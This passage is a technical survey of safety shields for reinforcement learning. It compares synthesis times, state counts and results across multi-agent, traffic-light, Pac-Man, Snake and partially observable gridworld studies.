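Cano and colleagues also simulated a vehicle approaching a wall under shields of increasing order. When the shield covered only collisions and speed, the vehicle broke the acceleration limit an average of 2.5 times per run and the snap limit 5.45 times. Adding the acceleration limit ended those violations but raised snap violations to 8.25 per run, perhaps partly because slower runs last longer and so contain more steps at which a violation can occur. With all four limits in the shield, there were no violations. The vehicle followed a fixed policy, so the simulations do not show how such a shield affects learning.

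They leave the effect on continuous motion to future work, and rounding could be a serious problem there. A vehicle moving steadily at 2.5 cells per step passes through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. Rounded down to whole cells, these positions are 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, which give a snap of 4 instead of the true value of zero. The limit on snap in C and D is 10.

Smaller cells would reduce this error relative to the limits, but would greatly increase the number of histories. Halving the cell width in two dimensions gives four times as many positions and about four times as many possible moves from each, so the number of four-position histories grows by a factor of about 4⁴ = 256.

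## Traffic and multi-agent systems: state counts that multiply

When several agents share a safety rule, such as never colliding, their state counts multiply, as they did for the linked water tanks. If each of m agents has s states and a actions, the joint game has up to s^m states and a^m joint actions in each state.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoided this growth by computing a separate, local shield for each agent. They write that this cut the computation from hours to seconds in two case studies, a line of cars and a chemical plant, but they timed joint synthesis only for the cars.

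### A line of cars

Up to ten cars drive in a line, extending the two-car cruise-control problem. The front car behaves randomly. Each of the others has a controller that chooses once per second whether to speed up by 2 m/s, slow down by 2 m/s or keep its speed. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, and every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

Brorholt and colleagues do not report state counts, but the model allows an estimate. If speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, there are 16 possible speeds and 199 safe gaps. Each controlled car then has 16 × 199 = 3,184 safe combinations of speed and gap. The front car also has 16 possible speeds, so m controlled cars give 16 × 3,184^m safe states.

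| Controlled cars | Gap limit | Estimated safe states | Joint actions | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m | 12,500 | 3 | 3 s |
| 1 | 200 m | 51,000 | 3 | 6.5 s |
| 2 | 50 m | 9.8 million | 9 | 78 min |
| 2 | 200 m | 162 million | 9 | under 3% done after 12 h |
| 9 | 200 m | 5 × 10³² | 19,683 | not attempted |

The rows with one controlled car are for the local shields. All nine controlled cars face the same situation, so they can share a single local shield, and synthesis for the ten-car platoon took only 6.5 seconds. The paper does not name the computer used.

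The unfinished run was slower than expected for its size. At the pace of the 78-minute run, 162 million states would take about 21 hours, so the program should have been more than halfway through after 12 hours. Memory may have been the problem. With nine joint actions and three choices for the front car, each state has up to 27 transitions, for a total of up to about 4.4 billion, or 17.5 GB at four bytes each.

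Brorholt and colleagues do not say whether the program was still building the game or already solving it. The percentage suggests it was still building, because a program can calculate in advance how many transitions it has to compute, but not how many sweeps a fixpoint iteration will need. If so, the joint model was never completed, and the run does not show how hard the game would have been to solve.

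### What a local shield takes for granted

A car's local shield observes only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In the model, two cars that collide come to an uncontrollable standstill. A car in the middle of the line cannot stop the car behind from ramming it, and once rammed it can no longer keep its distance from the car ahead. A worst-case game assumes that this ramming always happens, so no local shield exists for any car with another car behind it.

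Brorholt and colleagues solved this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent can rely on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. Synthesis starts with the rear car, which nothing can ram, so its shield can guarantee that it never hits the car ahead. The synthesis for the next car then leaves out every transition in which the car behind rams it, and so on up the line. The order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents would each be safe only if the other was. The cars do not have to communicate on the road, because the guarantees are already built into their shields.

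However, local shields may forbid more than necessary. Suppose two cars could safely speed up together, but would crash if the rear one sped up while the front one braked. A joint shield can forbid just that combination. A local shield has no access to the other car's next action, so it has to stop the rear car from speeding up at all.

Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it, although they had both kinds of shield for three cars with the 50-metre limit. Their learning experiments with ten cars, which scored agents by the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, give only a rough idea of its size. The best agents with local shields scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres if the score covers all nine controlled cars. The best agents trained without a shield, using the standard multi-agent algorithm MAPPO, averaged about 19 metres but drove so close together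 that they risked crashing. The ten-metre difference therefore combines the effects of the shields' restrictions, the other agents' unsafe driving and the two different learning methods.

The chemical plant needed local rules that were stricter than the original ones. Ten production units pass liquid to one another and to two consumers. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the two units that supply the consumers may not run dry. A unit that supplies a consumer cannot avoid running dry if the units that feed it are empty. Brorholt and colleagues therefore gave all ten units a local rule against running dry, including the eight that the original rule allowed to be empty. They worked out these local rules by hand and left an automatic method to future work.

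The plant's local shields took less than a second in total. Two computations were enough, because for this purpose the units differ only in whether they have one or two outgoing pipes. Brorholt and colleagues call a joint shield infeasible and did not try to compute one. They give each unit nine actions, which makes 9¹⁰ or about 3.5 billion joint actions. But each unit has three valves that are either open or closed, so it should have 2³ = 8 actions, which makes about 1.1 billion joint actions. Either way, there are far too many to list for every state.

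### Teams on a grid

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, computed joint shields for two robots on four grid maps. Each robot can move in four directions or stay put, so the pair has 25 joint actions. Synthesis succeeded on all four maps with two robots but failed with more. Every shield they obtained took less than two minutes to compute on a machine with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory.

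They attribute the failure to the poor scalability of shield synthesis but don't give a state count, a time limit or the stage at which it failed, so it is unclear whether the joint model could not be built or could not be solved. A rough calculation makes the failure look surprising. On a hypothetical map with 50 free cells, three robots have 50³ = 125,000 joint positions and 125 joint actions, or about 16 million transitions. A program that lists every transition should be able to handle that in 16 GB of memory. With four robots, there are 3.9 billion transitions. Unless the maps were much larger, the tool or its encoding of the game may have mattered as much as the number of states.

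As an alternative, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells and gave each block its own shield, which monitors whichever robots are inside. They call this factored shielding. A robot can cross into another block only if the shields of both blocks allow it. Otherwise, it waits.

This waiting makes the routes longer. The table gives the average number of steps trained robots needed to reach their targets. No collisions occurred under either kind of shield.

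| Map | Joint shield | Factored shields | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.03 | 7.31 | 4% |
| Pentagon | 12.08 | 13.20 | 9% |
| MIT | 28.38 | 29.96 | 6% |
| SUNY | 11.97 | 14.02 | 17% |

Factored shields also worked for four agents in a simulated arena. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues rounded the agents' positions to a grid and divided it into blocks of 5 × 5 cells. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another, while shielded agents never collided. Each agent is either in one of a block's 25 cells or outside the block, which gives at most 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations for four agents. A larger arena needs more blocks, but each block stays the same size.

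Brorholt and colleagues point out that factored shields gain little unless very few agents ever interact, because the size of a block's game still grows exponentially with the number of agents it covers.

### Shields that merge and split

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaced the fixed blocks with shields that follow the agents. Each shield covers only what its agent can reach within the next k steps. The program merges shields when their agents come close and splits them when the agents move apart. Agents no longer have to wait at borders, and on the grid maps they reached their targets in fewer steps than with factored shields.

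These games can be small. On an open grid, an agent can reach 25 cells within three steps, so a merged shield for two agents covers at most 25² = 625 pairs of positions, however large the map is. For four agents in the same place, the limit is 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of positions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes joint shielding when all the agents gather.

Xiao and colleagues tested four agents on grid maps and up to 12 in an unbounded arena where agents have momentum. With a known model of the agents' motion, there were no collisions. Factored shielding could not be used in this arena because it would require computing shields in advance for infinitely many blocks, so the obstacle was the model rather than the solver. Xiao and colleagues do not report synthesis times or state counts, or analyse how the running time grows. Twelve agents is the largest team in these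 studies, but it does not show how large a game the program solved, because most of the shields may have covered only one or two agents.

Looking only k steps ahead also weakens the guarantee. An agent that needs k + 1 steps to stop may be safe for the next k steps and still be certain to crash. Brorholt and colleagues object to the method for this reason. The agents in the collision-free tests had a strong brake, which makes such situations less likely. In another test without the brake, where the program had to learn how the agents move, the safety rate stayed above 90%.

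In the 2021 experiments by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, joint shields succeeded with two agents and failed only with more. Xiao and colleagues cite this work but write that joint shields fail for two agents.

In 2019, Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues proposed minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems, an earlier approach that avoids the joint game. According to Brorholt and colleagues, this method assumes a deterministic environment and a rule that already lists the valid actions. The shield only overrides forbidden actions and does not work out where an action might lead, which avoids the growth in states but requires someone to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

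### Traffic lights

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) attached shields to traffic lights. Unlike the other shields, these do not forbid any states. At every step, the shield receives a penalty equal to the difference between the longest north-south queue and the longest east-west queue, plus a fixed amount if it overrules the light's ordinary controller. The solver looks for the strategy with the lowest average penalty in a probabilistic model.

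A state consists of the queue lengths on four roads and the controller's current command, which is green for either north-south or east-west. Queues have no natural maximum, so Pranger and colleagues set a cap k and treated every longer queue as k cars. This gives 2 × (k + 1)⁴ states, or 512 for the initial cap of 3.

After the first 1,000 seconds of a simulation, the program recomputes the shield every 500 seconds. Each time, it updates its estimates of how the queues change. If a queue has exceeded its cap, the program raises that cap to the queue's longest observed length. In one simulation, traffic shifted towards the east-west direction after 500 seconds. By 6,000 seconds, the four caps had risen from 3 each to 10, 9, 13 and 4, which makes 2 × 11 × 10 × 14 × 5 = 15,400 states. Using a cap of 13 for all four queues would have required 76,832 states.

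Pranger and colleagues measured synthesis times for common caps on a computer with an Intel Core i7-7500U processor and 7.7 GB of memory. They compared their method with a 2019 program by Avni and colleagues, which treats the controller as an opponent, so it has to solve a game. The state counts below are calculated from the formula.

| Cap k | States | Probabilistic model | Game against the controller |
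|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.06 s | 1.5 s |
| 7 | 8,192 | 0.10 s | 85 s |
| 9 | 20,000 | 0.16 s | 632 s |
| 10 | 29,282 | 0.22 s | no result within 900 s |
| 20 | 388,962 | 3.0 s | no result |
| 30 | 1,847,042 | 15.5 s | no result |

The paper does not report how long the updates took during the simulations. Going by the table, an update with 15,400 states should take less than 0.2 seconds, and even a cap of 30 would leave plenty of time before the next update. Recomputing a shield at run time is therefore much easier here than for a mobile robot that has to act every 0.1 seconds.

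The game program took 4,000 times as long as the probabilistic method at k = 9. Both methods use the same queues and caps, and the probabilistic method built and solved its model in a fraction of a second, so the difference comes from solving the game, not from the size of the model. The game program has to improve two strategies in turn, one for the shield and one for the controller. It may have only narrowly missed the time limit at k = 10, since its time rose by a factor of 1.7 from k = 8 to k = 9, and another such increase would have brought it to about 18 minutes.

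This limit does not apply to safety games. Finding the best long-run average against an opponent is much harder than staying out of forbidden states, and a fixpoint iteration over 20,000 states should finish almost at once. The probabilistic method is faster because it assumes that the controller follows estimated probabilities. If the controller changes its behaviour, the shield may make poor choices until the next update. In the comparison by Pranger and colleagues, both kinds of shield performed equally well.

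For a simulation of part of Helsinki, Pranger and colleagues gave each of six junctions its own shield. With the initial caps, the six models have 6 × 512 = 3,072 states, whereas a joint model would have 512⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. When a closed section of highway sent cars onto smaller roads, the shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the ordinary controllers. Separate shields are possible because no rule links the junctions, but a shield cannot account for jams that the cars it lets through may cause at the next junction.

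The updates could probably be even faster. *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (Deixelberger, 2021), a master's thesis on the software behind these experiments, suggests storing the finished model and changing only its probabilities. An update would then rebuild the model only when a cap has changed.

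## Arcade games and warehouse robots: shields from probabilistic models

A worst-case game yields no shield if the environment can always win. Perfectly coordinated ghosts could probably corner Pac-Man in many mazes, although ordinary ghosts often fail to. A probabilistic shield therefore accepts some risk. It blocks an action only if the probability of an accident within a fixed number of steps (the horizon) is too high.

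### A risk for every action

The model behind such a shield is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes the risks backwards from the accident. Let pₖ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of an accident within k steps of state s. It is always 1 for an unsafe state, and p₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For these other states, each further step follows from the one before:

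pₖ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × pₖ₋₁(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum picks the safest action. The sum for a single action is that action's risk. A horizon of k takes k sweeps over the model. Each sweep stores a number for every state, whereas the fixpoint iteration stores only whether the state is still in the set.

The kiln from the first example shows the difference. Suppose that, with the heater off, a warm kiln turns hot 10% of the time and a hot kiln stays hot 1% of the time. With a horizon of three steps, the risks of a second hot reading in a row are:

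| Current reading | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| cool | 0 | 0 |
| mild | 0.1% | 0 |
| warm | 1% | 0.1% |
| hot | 100% | 1.1% |

A shield with a fixed limit of 0.5% lets a mild kiln get warm, which the worst-case shield never allowed. But in a hot kiln, neither action meets the limit, so the shield needs a fallback, such as allowing the safest action.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem with a relative limit. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the risk of the safest action, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This limit always leaves at least one action available. But if the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any, so it would keep the mild kiln from getting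 warm.

### Pac-Man: a trillion states, solved in pieces

In Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player, who collects dots in a maze. Jansen and colleagues estimated how the ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes. They counted how often a ghost took each turn when Pac-Man was, for instance, near and to the north. They then converted the counts into probabilities and used these in larger mazes.

A full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states because it records which dots are left. As in the maze of Alshiekh and colleagues, the safety model leaves out this record, and it has only about 10¹² states. The difference is a factor of 10³⁸, or about 2¹²⁶, which matches recording whether each of about 126 dots is left, a plausible number for the maze.

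Even the smaller model would fill a terabyte at one byte per state, and the machine (an Intel Core i7-4790K) had 16 GB of memory, so Jansen and colleagues never built the whole model. They used a horizon of 10 steps, which let them ignore any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man within that many steps. They computed the risks for each decision separately, using a model of only the states that could follow within the horizon. They also analyzed each ghost separately and combined the results. If two ghosts catch Pac-Man with independent probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one does is p + q − pq.

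The table gives the times on a single processor core and the share of training games that Pac-Man won. The times per call are calculated from the other columns.

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Total time | Time per call | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 9 min 44 s | 99 ms | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 17 min 52 s | 184 ms | 4% | 40% |
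| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 h 1 min | 71 ms | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5 h 32 min | 74 ms | 0% | 0% |

The piecewise method avoids most of the growth that would occur in a joint model. From the third maze to the fourth, the number of joint positions rises by a factor of up to 170,000 (counting walls as fields), but the computation took only 5.4 times as long. The calls are independent, so running them on four cores could have finished the largest maze in about an hour and a half.

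Jansen and colleagues write that they checked many models of roughly a million states each, which is hard to reconcile with 74 milliseconds per call. The traffic-light program of Pranger and colleagues took 15.5 seconds for 1.85 million states, and at that pace 269,426 models of a million states would take 26 days. Either most of the models were much smaller, or one model served many calls. No program solved a model of 10¹² states here, so when a paper credits shielding with handling environments of billions of states, it does not necessarily mean that a program solved a model of that size.

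Jansen and colleagues report that memory was not a problem because they split the work into pieces. Time was the remaining constraint, but they do not say how much they spent building the models and how much computing the probabilities.

The shielded player won no games in the largest maze, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that 10 steps are too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor and a ghost enters at each end. Pac-Man could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both separate risks are zero and so is the combined risk, even though Pac-Man is trapped. Corsi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they combined shields for single obstacles, and they solved it by running the fixpoint iteration again on the combined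 result.

### A warehouse with a few dangerous crossings

In the second case study, a forklift picks up packages from shelves and takes them to an exit while other forklifts do the same. Some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and the area around the exit is crowded. Jansen and colleagues saved work by computing the shield only for decisions at the crossings closest to the exit.

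| Crossings shielded | Average score | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings added very little benefit. A shield can therefore cover a small part of a model and still provide most of the benefit, if someone knows where the danger is concentrated. Jansen and colleagues report neither state counts nor computation times for the warehouse, so it is unclear how much computation this saved or what would have limited the shield's size.

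### Snake: computing the shield during play

A precomputed shield covers many situations the agent never meets. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) computes risks only for decisions the agent is about to make. The paper uses a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake has to eat five apples of its own colour without a collision. The snakes move along corridors and choose a direction only at crossings. While a snake travels down a corridor, the program computes the risks at the next crossing, allowing for everything the other snake might do in the meantime. If the other snake chooses a direction before then, the program can update the risks.

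Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 such computations for each horizon from 10 to 29 steps and for snakes of length 10 and 15. They used one map and a computer with an Intel Core i7-4700MQ processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 20 steps | under 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 steps | over 10 s | minutes |

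The time grows exponentially with the horizon. If the longest time triples from 1 to 3 seconds between 17 and 20 steps and keeps tripling every three steps, it should reach about 80 seconds at 29 steps, which roughly fits the table.

The length of the snakes made little difference to the measured times, even though longer snakes can lie across the map in far more ways. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the study, gives an upper bound on the number of states in each small model, on the order of h × lᵃ × lᵉ. Here h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and a and e are the numbers of decision points that the two snakes can reach within the horizon. With three decision points each, going from length 10 to 15 could multiply the number of states by 1.5⁶, or about 11. The measured times did not grow nearly that much,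 so the bound is far from tight. Length probably matters little because the program starts from the snakes' actual positions and has to consider only the ways they can bend from then on.

A larger map should not slow down the computation during play as long as the crossings are no closer together, though Könighofer and colleagues did not vary the map to test this. A precomputed shield, however, would have to cover every additional crossing in combination with every arrangement of the snakes.

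The 2020 and 2022 papers did not build a precomputed shield for Snake, so its size and construction time are estimates. The 2020 paper compares its online times with the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for Pac-Man with a horizon of 10, but that is a different game on a different map. The 2022 paper estimates that a Snake shield with a horizon close to 30 would take days, because each of the thousands of decision states takes more than 10 seconds on average. At exactly 10 seconds each, about 17,000 states would take two days. That would be inconvenient but feasible, since JuliaReach ran for 41 hours on the bouncing ball. The estimate also assumes that the states are processed one at a time, although they could be divided among many machines.

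Computing the shield during play avoids this long preparation, but each computation has a deadline. If a corridor takes one second to cross, the horizon can be about 17 steps. Könighofer and colleagues do not guarantee that a computation will finish in time, and they recommend the method only where the agent can wait. A factory robot whose tasks take minutes could use a horizon close to 30. An agent that has to decide at every step would have almost no time to compute, and its model would be larger because it would contain more decisions. The limit for Snake is therefore the time available to build and check a small model. The measurements combine building and checking, so it is unclear which took longer.

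With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a training game to a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

In the 2022 study, Könighofer and colleagues also removed the shield after training. They trained neural networks to play aggressively by cutting off the other snake, then had each network play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

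| Training | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties for blocked actions, strict limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties for blocked actions, loose limit | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained behind a shield had less opportunity to learn which actions were dangerous, and penalties for blocked actions only partly made up for this. Such agents therefore need the shield in operation as well as in training. If the shield is computed during play, that computation must continue for as long as the agent operates, whereas a precomputed shield requires only storage and a lookup.

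### Atari games: the emulator as the model

The emulator that runs an Atari game is a ready-made model of it. A program can save the emulator's state, try a sequence of actions, check whether something bad happens and restore the saved state. Könighofer and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Giacobbe and colleagues that shielded Atari games in a similar way, by looking a limited number of steps ahead. This approach needs no hand-written model of the game, but someone still has to define what counts as a violation.

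The emulator has too many possible states to list in advance. The Atari 2600's 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) different contents. Most of these never occur in a game, but there is no simple way to tell which ones do without exploring them. For Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing three relevant variables by hand.

A search from the current state needs to store only the states it reaches, but their number grows quickly. The console's joystick and button allow 18 inputs. Trying every sequence of three inputs takes 18³ = 5,832 runs, and every sequence of five takes about 1.9 million. Many games respond to fewer inputs, and different sequences often lead to the same state, so the real numbers can be much lower. As in Snake, the time for each decision limits how far ahead the program can look.

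### Keeping the total risk below a limit

A relative limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model. Every run ends with an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. Before that, the agent makes two decisions, each between a safe action and one that adds a 10% chance of immediate failure. One risky choice raises the total risk to 19%, and two raise it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

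Suppose the total may not exceed 20%. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action at the first decision, because 19% is less than twice 10%. The comparison is the same at the second decision, so the shield allows the risky action again, and the total reaches 27.1%. To prevent this, a shield has to take the agent's earlier actions into account.

Even with a complete record, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Heck and colleagues prove this with a model that amounts to a coin toss. After either result, the agent can choose between safety and certain failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. An agent that fails after only one of the two results is within the limit, but one that fails after both is not. If the coin lands on heads, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done after tails. To guarantee the limit, it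 has to forbid failure after at least one result, and so it interferes with an agent that fails only after that result and is within the limit. Shields that rule out all risk do not have this problem.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations the run did not reach. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and guarantees this, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield allows. A third kind starts with the safest actions and adds riskier ones that the agent has tried, as long as the total risk would stay within the limit even if the agent always took the riskiest actions allowed so far.

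Long episodes make this third kind slow. Heck and colleagues bound the time for one check by a multiple of |J| × L × |Act| × |S|, where |J| is the number of recorded choices, L is the length of the longest history, |Act| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. If the program records every step, doubling the length of the episodes doubles both |J| and L, so one check can take four times as long. There are also twice as many choices to check, so the total time can be up to eight times as long.

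The factor |S| is a worst case that applies only if an action can lead to any state. With 10,000 recorded choices, histories of 100 steps, four actions and a million states, the bound is 4 × 10¹². If each action has only two possible outcomes, the bound falls to 8 million.

The number of different histories is a more serious obstacle, and keeping track of past risk across them can limit a shield even when the model is small enough to solve. With two actions and two outcomes per action, each step can go four ways, so there are about a million histories of 10 steps and a trillion of 20. The shield allows a risky action only after a history it has on record, so in long episodes it may stay overly cautious for a long time. Heck and colleagues acknowledge that a permissive shield can require many records. They also propose a version that decides by the current state alone, which needs fewer records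 but cannot allow an action in a state on one occasion and forbid it there on another.

### TempestPy and small grids

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes probabilistic shields and connects them to standard learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a limit on the risk. A companion program writes the model automatically for a collection of small gridworlds, which removes much of the work that earlier studies did by hand.

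In one of these gridworlds, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents rarely fell into the lava, while unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. In another gridworld, TempestPy treats a patrolling adversary as a worst-case opponent, so the model combines probabilities with a game.

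These two rules have no fixed horizon, which makes it harder to know when to stop the computation. Many programs repeat their sweeps until the values barely change. Suppose a robot has a one in ten million chance of an accident at every step, forever. An accident is then certain in the long run, but a program that stops when no value changes by more than one in a million would stop after the first sweep and report almost no risk. Pranger and Könighofer added a method that avoids such errors for games.

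Pranger and Könighofer report no state counts or synthesis times for their gridworlds. They do say that TempestPy is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state individually. On a 20 × 20 grid, an agent and one adversary have at most 160,000 combinations of positions, but with three adversaries the maximum is 25.6 billion. Storing those at one byte each would take 25.6 GB, not counting transitions. Pranger and Könighofer therefore plan to add symbolic model checking. Computing the probabilities faster would not remove this limit, because it comes from storing the model explicitly.

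## Robots that see only part of their surroundings

All the shields discussed so far had access to the exact state of the game. A robot with limited sensors may be unable to determine its exact position, so its shield must track every state the robot might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

In an invented example, a robot moves along a corridor of two cells, cell 1 in the west and cell 2 in the east, with a staircase beyond each end. The two cells look the same to the robot. It must move west or east at every step, but if its wheels slip, it stays where it is and cannot detect this.

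| Where the robot may be | West | East | If wheels never slip | If wheels may slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | falls | heads for cell 2 | safe | removed in sweep 2 |
| cell 2 | heads for cell 1 | falls | safe | removed in sweep 2 |
| cell 1 or cell 2 | may fall | may fall | removed in sweep 1 | removed in sweep 1 |

If the wheels never slip, a robot that starts in a known cell can go back and forth forever. If they may slip, the robot can no longer tell which cell it is in after one step, so neither direction is safe. The solver therefore removes all three rows, and no shield exists. A robot that could tell the cells apart would be safe even with slipping wheels.

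The game has one state for every set of positions the robot might be in. Two positions give three sets, and N positions give up to 2^N − 1. The circuit shields of Bloem and colleagues had the same exponential growth, because their monitor tracked sets of automaton states. Sensors reduce the number of sets, because the robot can rule out every position that does not match what it currently observes. Only positions that produce the same observation can be in a set together, so the size of the largest group of such positions matters more than the size of the model.

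### Six tasks on small grids

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) trained shielded agents on six gridworld tasks. In Obstacle, a robot looks for the exit of a maze but senses only whether its current cell is a trap or the exit. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must cross the grid without running out of energy. In Rocks, a robot must collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones. In the other three tasks, the agent must avoid, escape or catch moving robots.

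The shield must keep the agent out of bad states and ensure that the agent can still reach its goal with probability one. Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

Carr and colleagues took their tasks and synthesis method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a probabilistic model that also specifies what the agent observes in each state. Junges and colleagues compared their method with a complete one, which builds the game over all sets in compressed symbolic form and then solves it. They used one core of a MacBook Pro, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

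| Task | Grid | States | Observations | Possible sets | Junges and colleagues' method | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 6 × 6 | 37 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Refuel | 6 × 6 | 270 | 36 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Rocks | 4 × 4 | 331 | 65 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
| Intercept | 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 2,002 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s | timeout |
| Evade | 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 2,202 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s | timeout |
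| Avoid | 6 × 6 | 5,976 | 3,300 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s | timeout |

Carr and colleagues obtained all six shields and write that each took at most a few minutes. The times in the 2022 preprint of their paper match those of Junges and colleagues to the second, so they were probably measured on the MacBook and not on the 32 GB Xeon machine that Carr and colleagues describe.

Junges and colleagues tried six more instances, with up to 13,021 states. Their own method solved each in under 13 minutes. The complete method solved none, running out of time on four and out of memory on two. One of those two was an 8 × 8 version of Obstacle with only 65 states. It has 2.9 × 10¹⁷ possible sets, or about 2⁵⁸, so about 58 of the 65 states must look alike to the robot. Storing one byte per set would take about 290,000 terabytes. The largest instance of Avoid has 200 times as many states but about the same number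 of sets, because its robot makes far more distinct observations.

A better sensor can therefore shrink the game. In Intercept, extending the agent's vision from one cell to two left the number of states unchanged but reduced the number of possible sets by a factor of 24. Synthesis time fell only from 116 to 86 seconds.

The shields also prevented violations during training. Over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, Carr and colleagues counted 3,153 violations without a shield and none with one. Switching the shield off abruptly after an initial phase led to 1,867 violations during training, while phasing it out gradually led to 27. In Snake, agents trained behind a shield came to depend on it, and phasing it out may reduce this dependence.

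### Finding safe sets without listing them

Junges and colleagues start from the goal and add sets they know to be safe, whereas the fixpoint iteration removes losing states.

1. The program writes a logical formula that describes a simple strategy, one that reacts to each observation in a fixed way without remembering earlier ones. The formula requires that the strategy never reach a bad state and that every state it passes through have a possible path to the goal.
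2. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for such a strategy.
3. If it finds one, the program collects the states that the strategy covers and groups them by observation. Each group is a safe set, because the same strategy works wherever in the group the robot is. Every smaller set inside it is safe too, so one stored group of 30 states stands for about a billion sets.
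4. The program adds a shortcut. From now on, reaching a known safe set counts as reaching the goal, since the robot can then follow the strategy already found.
5. The program searches again for a strategy that covers something new, and stops when the solver finds none.

One of the paper's examples shows why the shortcuts matter. A small maze has three dead-end passages that look alike. The middle one has the goal at its southern end, and the outer two end in traps. A robot that knows it is in an outer passage has to go north, but in the middle one it has to go south. A strategy without memory can't do both, because the passages look the same. In the first round, the solver finds a strategy that starts from the two cells north of the outer passages. In the second, it can combine "go north" with that strategy. The robot then acts differently in places that look the same, even though each search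 was for a strategy without memory.

Every set found this way is safe, but the program may miss some. A safe set that requires a more complicated strategy can stay outside the region, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. Giving strategies more memory could make the search complete, but it would also enlarge the formula. Junges and colleagues report that the region found on their benchmarks was the largest possible. However, the complete method finished on only three of the 12 instances within the published limits, so there is little to compare against for the larger ones.

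Growing the region lets the program stop early and still have a valid shield. For Avoid on the 6 × 6 grid, the program had covered the starting position after 10 seconds, with about 370,000 safe sets. Continuing to the end took 167 seconds and raised the number to 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A shield from the early stop would be just as safe but would leave the agent much less freedom.

### Splitting the map

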